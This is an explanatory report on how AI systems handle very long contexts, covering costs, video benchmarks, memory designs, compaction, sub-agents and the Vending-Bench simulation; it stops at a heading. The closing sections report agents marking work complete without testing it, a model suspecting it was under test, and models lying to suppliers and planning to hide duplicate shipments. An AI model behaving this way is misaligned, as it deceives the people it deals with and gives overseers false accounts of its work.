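If each chip in a 72-chip rack performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, around 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's current chips, the rack would process a million tokens in 20 seconds and ten million in half an hour. The 35 million tokens in Epoch AI's year of text would take about six hours. Ten billion tokens would require 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Even the 234 racks needed to hold the cache would take three months to fill it. An agent that watches events live would do the same total work, but could spread it over the whole period.

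Memory is no longer an obstacle in principle to holding a year of text, and the main problem is the cost of reserving a rack for one user. Holding months of video in a plain transformer's context would cost more than a normal customer would pay. Epoch AI also thinks long contexts will need better algorithms as well as more hardware.

### Current prices

Developers charge by the token, so the price of a video depends on its length and resolution. Gemini 4 Argon has cost $4 per million input tokens since an introductory discount ended on 30 November, according to AI Toolbox. At that price, an hour of video at default resolution costs $1.37 to read, and a full window costs a little over $4. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million tokens, or 26 cents for the same hour, until the end of December, after which both prices double.

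Each question incurs the full price of the video's tokens again unless the provider caches them. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google charges a tenth of the normal rate to read cached tokens, plus $0.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Ten questions about a one-hour video, all asked within an hour, would cost $2.57 without caching and 66 cents with it, excluding the charge for the answers.

Because of the storage fee, caching saves money only if the video is used often. Reading a million tokens from the cache instead of processing them again saves 67.5 cents, which covers 81 minutes of storage. If the next question comes later than that, deleting the cache and processing the video again is cheaper. Keeping the cache therefore makes sense for an agent that checks a recording every few minutes, but not for one that needs it once a day.

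Keeping Epoch AI's 35 million tokens cached for a year would cost about $153,000 at the current storage rate, and twice that at the rate that starts in January. Caching the ten-billion-token version would cost $5,000 an hour now and $10,000 an hour from January. Nobody sells windows of either size, so these figures are extrapolated from today's price list.

The listed price probably would not hold at that length. At $0.75 per million tokens, reading all 35 million afresh would cost $26. But six hours on a 72-chip rack is more than 400 chip-hours, which would cost well over $1,000 at a few dollars each. Flash is presumably smaller and more efficient than Llama 3 70B, but unless its attention avoids quadratic growth, a flat price per token would fall below cost once the context was long enough.

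Some developers charge more for long prompts. Willison (2026) noted in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher rate for prompts above 200,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 for prompts above 272,000, while Anthropic had dropped any such premium for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles from $2 to $4 per million tokens. Anthropic's flat price could mean that its models handle long inputs more cheaply than a plain transformer would, or that customers with short prompts help pay for long ones.

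### Do most of the pixels matter?

People remember years of work without anything like ten billion tokens of video, which suggests that most of the footage is useless. Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs on about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist hits around ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Other demanding tasks, such as memorising a shuffled pack of cards against the clock, gave rates of the same order.

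At one bit per letter and four letters per token, 10 bits a second is 2.5 tokens a second, so a million-token window would last 111 hours instead of 33 minutes. Epoch AI's figure for thinking at the speed of speech works out to nearly the same rate, 2.8 tokens a second. Both figures rest largely on how fast people produce language, so their agreement is less significant than it looks.

Video contains a great deal of waste, and part of it is repetition. Uncompressed full-HD video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, and a streaming service sends it in about five million with little visible loss. This works whatever the viewer is interested in, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are so alike that software can predict most of them. Models could save tokens in the same way, for instance by skipping frames in which nothing has changed.

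Getting from five million bits a second down to ten means discarding another 499,999 of every 500,000 bits, which is safe only if you know what the remaining bits will be used for. Zheng and Meister's typist needs the letters on the page but not the colour of the ink. If a document examiner asks the next day whether the signature was in blue or black, the 10 bits a second kept for typing won't include the answer.

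If someone may later ask any one of a million unrelated yes-or-no questions about a recording, an agent needs to store a million bits to be sure of answering. If it knows in advance which question is coming, it can store the one-bit answer and delete everything else. For example, an agent told to watch a security camera for a red van can keep just a short list of the times it appeared, but that list won't help if the police later ask about a cyclist.

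The figure of 10 bits a second covers deliberate choices, such as which key to press, but not the constant small corrections that keep a person upright or a cup level. A robot learning from video would need that detail.

For much office work, people can predict well enough what will matter, which is why meeting minutes are usually more useful than a recording. When they can't, the safest course is to keep the footage outside the context window and look again once the question is known. Ordinary storage is cheap enough for this. Compressed at five megabits a second, Epoch AI's 231 days of video would take up about 12.5 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Some Gemini models can already fetch parts of a video on demand. Google released this mode in September 2026 and says it uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos.

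## How well do models answer questions about hours or weeks of video?

The best models correctly answer nearly nine in ten questions about hour-long videos. On recordings that cover days or weeks, the best scores range from about 40 to just under 80 out of 100, depending on the test and on how the system searches for the answer. A week recorded by one person's camera glasses, about 44 hours of footage, would take about 15 million tokens at Gemini's default settings, which is more than any leading model can process at once. One of the strongest systems on such recordings searches written notes about the video instead of the video itself.

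### An hour of video in one window

Hour-scale tests mostly use multiple-choice questions. Video-MME, an older test, has 2,700 questions about 900 videos, 300 of which last between 30 and 60 minutes. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (Rege, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 82.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on those 300. The model received the sound but only 256 frames of each video. The long videos average 41 minutes (*Ego-R1*, 2025), so it saw about one frame every ten seconds.

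Rege and colleagues built an agent that reached 74.1% with even fewer frames, 50 per video, which it chose using a transcript and written captions. Each question has four options, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. After correcting for guessing, about two thirds of the questions seem to need no more than 50 well-chosen frames and some text.

Scores on newer tests are also high. Given whole videos at one frame a second, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.5% on 1H-VideoQA and 85.1% on LVBench, two long-video tests, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026). Harder questions lowered its accuracy more than longer videos did. It scored 73.7% on Minerva, which tests complex reasoning. The Minerva videos must be much shorter, since they took about 81,000 tokens each, or roughly 14 minutes' worth at the default rate.

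In Google's chart for 1H-VideoQA, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 80%, Claude Opus 5 about 65% and Grok 4.6 about 60%. Google chose the test and the settings, which included low image detail for OpenAI's model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The chart is therefore better evidence that models can handle an hour of video than that any one company leads.

### Longer videos, but not much harder questions

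METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to extend time horizons from software to other kinds of task. The measure suited video poorly because a video's length barely predicted whether a model would answer correctly. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from that trend that the model would score below 50% only on videos longer than a thousand minutes. On another test, whose videos ran from eight seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score fell only about 10% from the shortest group to the longest, and agents often did worse on the shortest clips than on slightly longer ones.

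The long videos may have been mostly irrelevant footage, with the relevant part no longer than in shorter videos. METR tested this on CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each question. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 3,000 questions fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the margin of error included zero.

METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. Answering a question about a film usually means combining a few moments, whether the film lasts five minutes or fifty. With so few steps, errors have little chance to compound, so these tests are more like the search for a green umbrella in nine novels than the 300-move maze. People can also skip ahead in a video, so its running time isn't a good measure of how long the task takes them.

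The finding applies to benchmark questions and doesn't show that a model could do a job that requires attention to every minute, such as logging each time a nurse washes their hands during a shift. METR's data also stopped at about an hour, and the check on relevant footage used one small model that answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Length did matter in a test called TimeScope, which hides short clips in longer videos. In results that Willison described in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near 100% up to 20 minutes but fell to 65% at eight hours, and GPT-4.1 fell from 95% to 30%. Eight hours of video at one frame a second would not have fitted in either model's context window, so the models must have received fewer frames per second, which can miss a clip of a few seconds. Extra footage seems to do little harm while the sample still includes the relevant moment and the moment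 is easy to recognise, but a lot of harm once the sample misses it.

### Searching a video instead of watching it

A system can avoid sparse samples by looking closely at only part of the video. For example, a student might ask which figure a lecturer corrected on a slide during a 90-minute lecture.

1. The model skims. At 125 words a minute, the transcript takes about 15,000 tokens, and in it the model finds "sorry, that should be" at minute 52.
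2. It chooses a segment, here the 30 seconds around those words.
3. It looks again in more detail. Two frames a second at 280 tokens each come to 16,800 tokens, which is enough to read the slide.
4. It answers, or goes back to the transcript if the slide turns out to be the wrong one.

The search takes about 32,000 tokens. Processing the full lecture at the same resolution and one frame per second would take 1.5 million tokens, more than the context window can hold.

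Developers could already build such a loop themselves. On 1 September 2026, Google built one into some of its Flash models (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). The model selects which parts of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript. Google advertises up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% better accuracy than when the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, takes in the whole video at one frame a second and low resolution.

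| Test | Tokens, whole video | Tokens, search | Accuracy, whole video | Accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |

PPC Land points out that the largest token saving and the largest accuracy gain come from different tests. The 88% token saving applies to the two tests with long videos. The 7% accuracy gain is a relative gain on Minerva, equal to 5.3 percentage points, and the model saved only 58% of its tokens on that test. For an hour-long video, the search used about as many tokens as eight minutes of footage would take at the default rate, with no loss of accuracy.

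The cost falls less than the token count, probably because searching requires more reasoning, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. On Google's chart, a question from 1H-VideoQA costs about 10 cents with search and 25 cents without, a saving of 60%. Google gives no figures for speed. A search makes several passes one after another. Google's guide to video input recommends the ordinary mode for clips under five minutes when a quick answer matters, or when every frame matters.

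Search can only succeed if the first skim contains some trace of the answer. If the lecturer had changed the number on the slide without mentioning it, the transcript would not have helped. The model would have had to find the change in a coarse sample of frames or watch the whole video.

### A week through somebody's glasses

Most tests on days of video use the same recordings. For *EgoLife*, six people lived together for a week and wore camera glasses all day. *EgoLife* (2025) includes about 3,000 multiple-choice questions on the footage, called EgoLifeQA, and researchers usually report results on the 500 about one participant, Jake. *WorldMM* (2025) counts 44.3 hours of his video and gives examples of the five kinds of question:

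- objects: "Who used the screwdriver first?"
- events, such as when the group last discussed making tiramisu
- habits: "What food does Alice love to eat?"
- relationships, such as who usually sings when Shure plays the guitar
- unfinished business: "What are we planning to do in the afternoon?"

Many of these questions can be answered from only one or two moments in the video. Ego-R1-Bench has further questions about the same footage. The best system on it in 2025, a small model trained to call search tools, scored 46.0%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 38%.

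*EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 questions that are harder to answer from a single moment. On average, each one requires evidence from 5.1 segments and a search through 25.9 hours of video. Some are about where an object has been, such as a bowl that moves from the counter to the sink to the dining table over several hours. Others require counting the different objects of one kind, putting events in order, or predicting where a person is likely to go after lunch. The best of 17 models and agents, Gemini 3 Flash, got 39.6% right. Adding frames, captions or transcripts did not consistently help.

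MM-Lifelong, from *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), includes video from outside this one household. Its 181.1 hours consist of a day of video-game play, a week of EgoLife footage, and 105.6 hours of livestreams by one traveller over 51 days. Its 1,289 questions have no answer options, so guessing helps much less. To answer one of them, a model must list every time the streamer sang a particular song on a subway, in several cities. People who could consult the full video answered 88% of the questions correctly.

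The best model that received the frames directly, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 31.6 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens of input, 33.0 with 256,000 and 31.7 with a million, so thirty times as many frames made almost no difference. At 70 tokens a frame, 32,000 tokens would cover the livestreams at one frame every 14 minutes, and a million at one every 27 seconds. One frame every 27 seconds can still miss a brief event, but the similar scores suggest that the model also used the additional frames poorly.

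The same model did better, scoring 42.3, when it ran as an agent in Codex with tools for inspecting the footage. Its score on the EgoLife week was 32.8, down from 36.8 with a million tokens of frames, so the improvement came from the other two parts. Codex was better than the human testers at identifying the five-minute periods that contained the evidence, with an overlap score of 52 against their 38, but its answers were much worse than theirs. Chen and colleagues attributed 29% of its errors to poor checking. In some cases the agent had conflicting descriptions of the same frames and still gave a definite answer.

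### Does the memory need an elaborate structure?

Researchers have mostly approached the week-long tests by building a memory of the video in advance. Rege and colleagues' system, EGAgent, builds a graph of people, objects and places. A model reads the transcripts and written scene descriptions and extracts four kinds of relationship: talks to, interacts with, mentions and uses. The system stores each relationship as a row in a database, with its start and end times and the supporting text. A row might record that Jake talked to Alice from 14:05 to 14:09 on day three.

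To find out who usually sits next to Jake in taxis on shopping trips, a planning agent first searches the speech and the frames for taxi rides. It then queries the graph for people who interacted with Jake at those times. If an exact query finds nothing, the agent widens the time range, accepts partial matches and finally drops the relationship type from the query. A second model filters the results for each sub-question, and a third writes the answer.

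EGAgent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.5% on EgoLifeQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 46.8% when given the transcripts and 3,000 evenly spaced frames, about one a minute. EGAgent used only slightly more tokens per question (an average of 880,000 versus 807,000), so its advantage came from better-chosen material. On Video-MME's hour-long videos, where evenly spaced frames are much closer together, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better alone, scoring 82.0% with 256 frames and the sound, compared with 74.1% as part of EGAgent.

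The graph seems to have contributed less than the search. GPT-4.1 scored 36.0% from captions of the whole week without any search. EGAgent with GPT-4.1 scored 48.6% using only frames and transcripts, and 50.7% with the graph added. Adding the graph raised accuracy on relationship questions from 40.0% to 53.6% but lowered it on object questions from 48.0% to 44.0%.

A score of 36% on this test means very little. A small model that saw only 64 frames of Jake's week, about one every 42 minutes, scored 36.4%, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-4.1 did little better using speech alone, scoring 36.8% with a graph built only from the transcripts and no frames to search. Those transcripts were also unusually good because people had labelled who was speaking, which an assistant in real glasses would have to work out for itself.

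### One text record per minute

*VideoJSON* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, uses text records instead of the graph. A small vision model writes one record for each minute of video, working from one frame a second and a transcript of the speech. The record contains a detailed caption and separate fields for events, people, objects, places, visible text and anything unexpected. The model describes each minute separately, before anyone asks a question. A week of Jake's footage becomes about 2,700 records.

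A coding agent then answers questions by writing short programs that search the records. Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about what someone usually does after dinner. The first program finds every event that mentions dinner and prints when it ended. The agent reads these times and writes a second program to print the records from the minutes that followed. A third program can count the days on which a likely activity, such as playing cards, appears. The agent can make up to 30 model calls per question and has no access to the video.

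The table compares VideoJSON with MAGIC-Video, a system that searches a complicated graph of episodes, people and clips. Both used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Test | VideoJSON | MAGIC-Video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLifeQA | 77.4 | 70.4 | 7.0 |
| Ego-R1-Bench | 78.0 | 58.0 | 20.0 |
| MM-Lifelong, week | 59.75 | 35.0 | 24.75 |

Ego-R1-Bench had only 50 questions here, so the 20 points amount to ten questions. The footage for all three rows comes from the same household. VideoJSON did well on other footage too, scoring 64.75 on MM-Lifelong's day of gameplay and 48.4 on the livestreams. Chen and colleagues have since changed how they score MM-Lifelong, so these two scores can't be compared with Codex's.

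VideoJSON scored 52.2% on EgoMemReason, 12.6 points above the previous best. It got 86% of questions about the order of events right, compared with an earlier best of 44%. Each record in its list has a time, so a program can sort them. On counting questions it scored 32%, below the earlier best of 50%. To count the mugs in a house, a system has to know whether "a white mug" on Monday and "Alice's cup" on Wednesday are the same object, and nothing connects the two descriptions if separate calls to the model wrote them.

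As with EGAgent, much of the gain came from how the system searched. When Guo and colleagues replaced the agent's programs with an ordinary keyword search, the average score on four tests fell from 63.3 to 52.5. They also gave the coding agent MAGIC-Video's memory, rebuilt with newer captions. It scored 50.25 on the MM-Lifelong week, 15 points higher than MAGIC-Video with its own search. VideoJSON also gained more than MAGIC-Video from a stronger model. A fixed search procedure may therefore hold back later models that could devise a better one. Once the records exist, a question costs about 1.5 cents at DeepSeek's prices.

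### Why did access to the video hardly help?

Guo and colleagues also let the agent pick a stretch of video and ask a question about it, which the model answered after watching that stretch. The average score rose from 63.3 to 64.6, while the cost per question more than doubled. The score fell by 2 points on EgoLifeQA and rose by 0.75 on MM-Lifelong's week of video, 2.5 on its day of video and 4.25 on its livestreams. With 200 questions in each set, each score has a standard error of about three points, so any one of these changes could be due to chance.

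Captions can't be sufficient in general, because VideoJSON got about half of the livestream questions wrong, while people who could watch the video got 83% of them right. The answers were in the footage, but the agent did not get them from either the records or the video.

Another possibility is that the questions seldom ask about things that captions leave out. For EgoMemReason, for example, Wang and colleagues had one model caption the video and another write questions from the captions, which people then checked and revised. A detail missing from every caption was unlikely to prompt a question. EgoMemReason was not part of the experiment with video access, but Chen and colleagues list EgoLife's questions as partly machine-made too, and their own as written by hand. Video access helped on all three hand-written sets and not on EgoLifeQA, which fits this explanation, though the differences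 are small. Even people writing questions by hand tend to ask about what they noticed, and a good captioning model will often have described it too.

The agent may also have failed to recognise when it needed to check the video, because captions don't indicate what they omit. Chen and colleagues found that missing evidence caused about 75% of the errors made by two other video agents. They warn that such gaps are hard to detect because a summary can be coherent and accurate but incomplete. Guo and colleagues later trained a small model on 64 successful searches, most of which had used the video. After training, the model consulted the video on 44–58% of questions, up from 16–30%, and its score on the MM-Lifelong week rose from 38.5 to 46.75. It also got better at searching the text, so not all of the improvement can be credited to consulting the video more often.

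The evidence suggests that the tests require little visual detail and that agents are poor at judging when to look at the video. It gives less support to the idea that text can replace video. In a direct test, people would watch the footage and write questions about details missing from the records, and the agent would then answer them with and without the video. If the video tool still made no difference to the scores, the problem would be how the agent uses it.

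### A ring on the windowsill

Suppose Alice takes off her ring before washing the dishes on Tuesday evening and puts it on the windowsill, behind the soap. The ring is visible for three seconds. In the record for that minute, Alice washes the dishes while Jake dries them, they talk about Saturday's trip, and a pan soaks in the sink. This description is accurate and would have seemed complete on Tuesday, but it leaves out the ring.

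On Friday, Jake asks where Alice left her ring. The agent searches the records for "ring" and finds several mentions of ringing phones. It tries "jewellery" and finds nothing. The agent can't tell from the records whether Alice never took the ring off on camera, or she did and the captioning model left that out.

If the footage still exists, the agent can reason that people take off rings to wash up, cook or shower. Suppose the records list 14 minutes of Alice washing dishes that week. Rewatching those minutes at one frame a second and 280 tokens a frame takes about 235,000 tokens, a quarter of a large context window. The caption doesn't contain the answer, but it leads the agent to the right footage. If the agent has no idea where to look, it can search the whole week of footage for the answer. That takes about 45 million tokens in dozens of separate calls and costs around $33 at the current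 price of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Without the footage, the answer is lost, though a more detailed caption might have preserved it. Better captions sometimes help. When Guo and colleagues replaced an older captioning model with a newer one, the score on the day of gameplay rose from 49 to 61, but scores on EgoLifeQA and the two other parts of MM-Lifelong rose by less than three points. No caption can list everything in 60 frames, and the captioning model has to choose which details to include without knowing what Jake will ask three days later.

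### When the frames are gone

A system that answers questions about streaming video must continuously choose what to keep, because frames arrive one after another, its memory is fixed, and the question comes later. This is stricter than EgoMemReason, which limits a system to footage from before the question but lets it review that footage after seeing the question. It also rules out a family of compression methods that Rege and colleagues describe, which use the question to decide which frames to keep.

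The simplest method is to keep evenly spaced frames and widen the spacing as the recording grows. A million-token window holds about 14,000 frames at 70 tokens each. By the end of Jake's week, that allows one frame every 11 seconds, so there is a 27% chance that at least one kept frame shows Alice's ring. For a recording as long as MM-Lifelong's livestreams, the chance is 11%. Old and new events lose frames at the same rate, and brief events are the first to be missed entirely.

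Many systems instead select by change, dropping or merging frames that look like the previous one. MovieChat, an early example, merges visual tokens into a sparse long-term memory. This works well for a camera in an empty corridor, where a change in the picture usually means that something has happened, but badly in a kitchen. Alice's hand moves constantly while she washes up, and the ring on the windowsill alters a tiny part of the picture. In their error analysis, Chen and colleagues found cases like this, where the sample kept the surrounding scene but lost a brief change. They conclude that similarity is a poor guide to what can be thrown away, because similar-looking moments can contain different facts.

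A system can also select by meaning, using a model to decide what to record. GROVE, which Guo and colleagues describe briefly, sorts a stream into momentary records, longer episodes and patterns that recur across days, and searches each level differently. With GPT-5.2, it scored between 20 and 24 on the three parts of MM-Lifelong under the old scoring, while VideoJSON scored between 33 and 42 with a much weaker model. VideoJSON's records would also work for streaming, with a delay of about a minute, because it describes each minute separately and doesn't need the frames afterwards. EGAgent's graph can also grow as new text arrives, although the agent searches stored frames as well.

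Chen and colleagues recommend that such memories keep changes of state even when the scene looks the same, and that they record gaps in observation. With a note that nobody described the windowsill on Tuesday, the agent still could not find the ring, but it would not tell Jake that Alice never took it off.

Storage is cheap enough to keep the frames, but glasses that record all day also record everyone nearby, so privacy may be a good reason to delete the footage. If a device deleted its footage after 48 hours and kept only the text, it could still find the ring on Wednesday but not on Friday, when the footage would be gone.

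## How do agents keep working after the window is full?

When a job outgrows the context window, the harness can shorten what the window holds, or the agent can keep notes in files or hand parts of the job to other model calls that start with empty windows. In 2026, agents using these methods ran a simulated business for a year with only about 69,000 tokens in context, and solved a famous open problem in mathematics. All of these methods lose some information, and they suit some jobs much better than others.

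### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of a context with a summary, so the same agent can continue with a shorter history. Claude Code drops redundant tool outputs and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a digest of Anthropic's advice to developers. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, another digest, recommends tuning the summaries to capture everything relevant before cutting what is superfluous.

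Suppose a job produces 20 million tokens of instructions, files, tool results and the agent's own output, and the window holds one million. If the summaries are short enough to ignore, the job fills the window 20 times and needs 19 compactions. A fact from the first window that survives each compaction with probability 0.95 is still there at the end with probability

0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

In practice the chance would be lower, because harnesses compact the context before the window is full and the summary takes up room. If the harness cuts the context from 800,000 tokens to 100,000 each time, the job needs 28 compactions and the chance falls to 24%.

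Facts that turn up later go through fewer compactions, so after 19 compactions about 64% of all the facts in the job would still be in the context. But the early facts often include what the user asked for. For those to have a 90% chance of lasting to the end, each compaction would have to preserve 99.4% of facts. A harness can avoid the problem for the user's instructions by copying them word for word into every new context.

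Using 0.95 for every compaction is a simplification. A fact is probably most likely to be lost in the first compaction, when it is one detail among a million tokens rather than part of a short summary. If it has a 50% chance of surviving the first compaction and a 99% chance of surviving each later one, it reaches the end 42% of the time, nearly the same as with the constant rate. But almost all the loss then happens in the first summary, so a developer should work on improving that one.

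Compaction can also leave unwanted behavior unchanged. In an engineering post on harnesses for long-running apps, Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which a model starts wrapping up a job early as it approaches what it treats as its context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone was not enough, so Anthropic's harness instead cleared the window and started a new agent with a written handover of the current state and next steps. A reset removes old material that could mislead the agent, but the new agent loses anything the handover leaves out. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and went back to automatic compaction.

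### Clearing old tool results

Much of an agent's context is material it could retrieve again, such as the contents of a file. Tool-result clearing, as defined in Anthropic's developer documentation, deletes old results of this kind but keeps a record of each tool call. For example, an agent that read auth.ts an hour ago can still see that it did so, and can reopen the file if needed.

If four fifths of the tokens in the 20-million-token job are results like these, clearing them leaves four million tokens. The job then needs only three compactions, so a fact from the first window now has an 86% chance of lasting to the end.

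Clearing works badly for results that the agent can't reproduce. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and the agent can't recover the output of a test run from before an edit without undoing the edit. Clearing also costs money, because the tokens after an early result can't be read from the cache once that result is cleared. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading 200,000 remaining tokens again costs up to $1.60, compared with 4 cents from the cache. It therefore makes sense to clear results rarely, and many at a time.

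### Notes, task lists and version control

An agent can avoid summarising the same fact repeatedly by writing it to a file. If it has a 95% chance of writing the fact down and rereads the file in every new window, the fact has a 95% chance of being available at the end, however many compactions there are. But the agent has to judge in advance which facts will be worth knowing.

Files alone are not enough to keep a long job organised. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) called consistent progress across many context windows an open problem. A summary of that post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures Anthropic saw. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken, unexplained code. Agents in later sessions sometimes saw earlier progress and declared the whole project finished.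 Others marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

*Seven Mental · 心智七篇* describes Anthropic's remedy, in which a first agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features the finished program should have. Each later session starts by reading the progress file and the history of changes. The agent then picks one feature, builds it, tests it in a browser, saves the change and marks the feature as passing. That mark is the only part of the list it may edit. The list is in JSON, a rigid data format, because agents are less likely to make stray edits there than in an ordinary text document.

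The history of changes comes from Git, the version-control system most programmers use. Git stores every saved version of a project with a short message about what changed. Osmani points out in *Agent Harness Engineering* that an agent can use Git to track progress, undo errors and try an idea on a separate branch.

Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness* rates such files above any form of compaction because their information is "lossless and always available". This is true of the code but less true of the reasons behind it, which survive only if the agent put them in a message or a note. An agent may remove a strange-looking line because nobody recorded the bug it prevented.

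### Sub-agents

An agent can also delegate one focused task to a sub-agent, which works in its own window and returns only the result. According to The Daily Compress, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

At 50,000 tokens per sub-agent and 1,500 per summary, the 20-million-token job would take 400 sub-agents. Their summaries would total 600,000 tokens, which would fit in the lead agent's window without compaction. Each fact would be summarized once instead of 19 times. This assumes that the job can be split into 400 independent pieces.

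Research divides fairly well among agents, because they can look into different questions at the same time. The online handbook *Context Engineering* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single agent. Part of that gain may come from extra work, since a team uses more tokens than one agent. The system's sub-agents write their output to files, so the lead agent can look up details that a summary left out.

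### Searching the input with code

Sub-agents and compaction both start from text that some model has read. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long input out of the main model's window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only its length, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model then writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. The programs store the results in further variables. The model sees only the first part of anything its programs print, so its own context grows slowly, and it can assemble an answer longer than its window. VideoJSON's agent similarly used short programs to search written records of a video.

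The table shows scores with GPT-5, whose window held 272,000 tokens.

| Method | Questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling and counting entries (131,000 tokens) | Finding matching pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 0 (does not fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
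| Recursive model, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first task, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did as well as the recursive model. With 150 questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. So when an answer depends on a few documents out of a thousand, it seems to be enough for the agent to search the text outside its context window. Compaction did worse, but the comparison was a little unfair to it because Zhang and colleagues used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money.

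The recursive method outperforms reading the input directly when the answer depends on nearly every line. The third task asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The input fits easily in GPT-5's window, but the model got almost nothing right by reading it. A recursive model can send the entries to a smaller model for labelling, then use ordinary code to match the labels. Zhang and colleagues saw agents resort to keyword searches when they couldn't call a model inside the loop.

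On the document questions, a run of the method with one level of calls cost 99 cents on average, with a standard deviation of $1.22 because some runs kept making calls without finding an answer. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, made many more programming errors, and on several tasks it did worse with more levels of calls. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-8B on only 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved its performance by 28% in the median case.

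### A year behind a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. No single decision was hard, but a run took up to 2,000 messages and about 25 million tokens. The harness showed the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and provided three kinds of database for notes.

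Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Failures tended to start when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, tried to stock the machine, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed this. In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then found that the daily fee was still being charged and reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. It may have continued because its recent history was full of the same mistake.

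Epoch AI's argument that these models derailed before their windows were full holds only for the windows the models were built with, which ranged from 100,000 to two million tokens. The harness allowed only 30,000 tokens, and seven of the nine models filled that space before their sales stopped, 51 days before in Sonnet's case. Lost information could therefore have played a part, but two other results suggest that it was not the main cause. The mistake about deliveries happened while the relevant email was still recent, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000 or 30,000. The notes also helped less than they could have. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never looked at it again.

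The successor test simulates a full year, with suppliers who overcharge or go bankrupt and customers who demand refunds. AI Engineer (2026) reproduces a slide from a May talk that lists 2,000 turns for this test and 175 or fewer for the others shown. The harness has better tools for notes and reminders and trims the context to about 69,000 tokens, according to the guide *Vending-Bench* (2026).

That guide lists Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478 as the top score in late November 2025. GPT-6 Astra now leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, unlike the models in Backlund and Petersson's original test. If the harness has stayed the same, a larger window can't explain the improvement, because the harness gives every model the same short history. In that case, the models must be making better decisions or taking better notes.

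The task also makes it fairly easy to manage with a short memory. The bank balance, the stock and the old emails all exist outside the context, and the agent can look them up at any time. What it needs from its notes is mostly which suppliers are honest and what sells. (Andon Labs gives 60 to 100 million output tokens for a run, but this can't be right for GPT-6 Astra. At the public price that Willison uses, $50 per million, its $810 run would pay for at most 16 million.)

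The money a model makes depends on more than whether it stays on course. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to several vending sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It suspected all year that it was taking a test, mentioned having read the paper, bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. This is a failure of judgment, or perhaps of motivation, and has little to do with memory.

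Some models also made money by lying. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Notes preserve bad decisions as reliably as good ones, and an agent that reads them in a new window doesn't see how it reached those decisions.

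### Pokémon and a music studio

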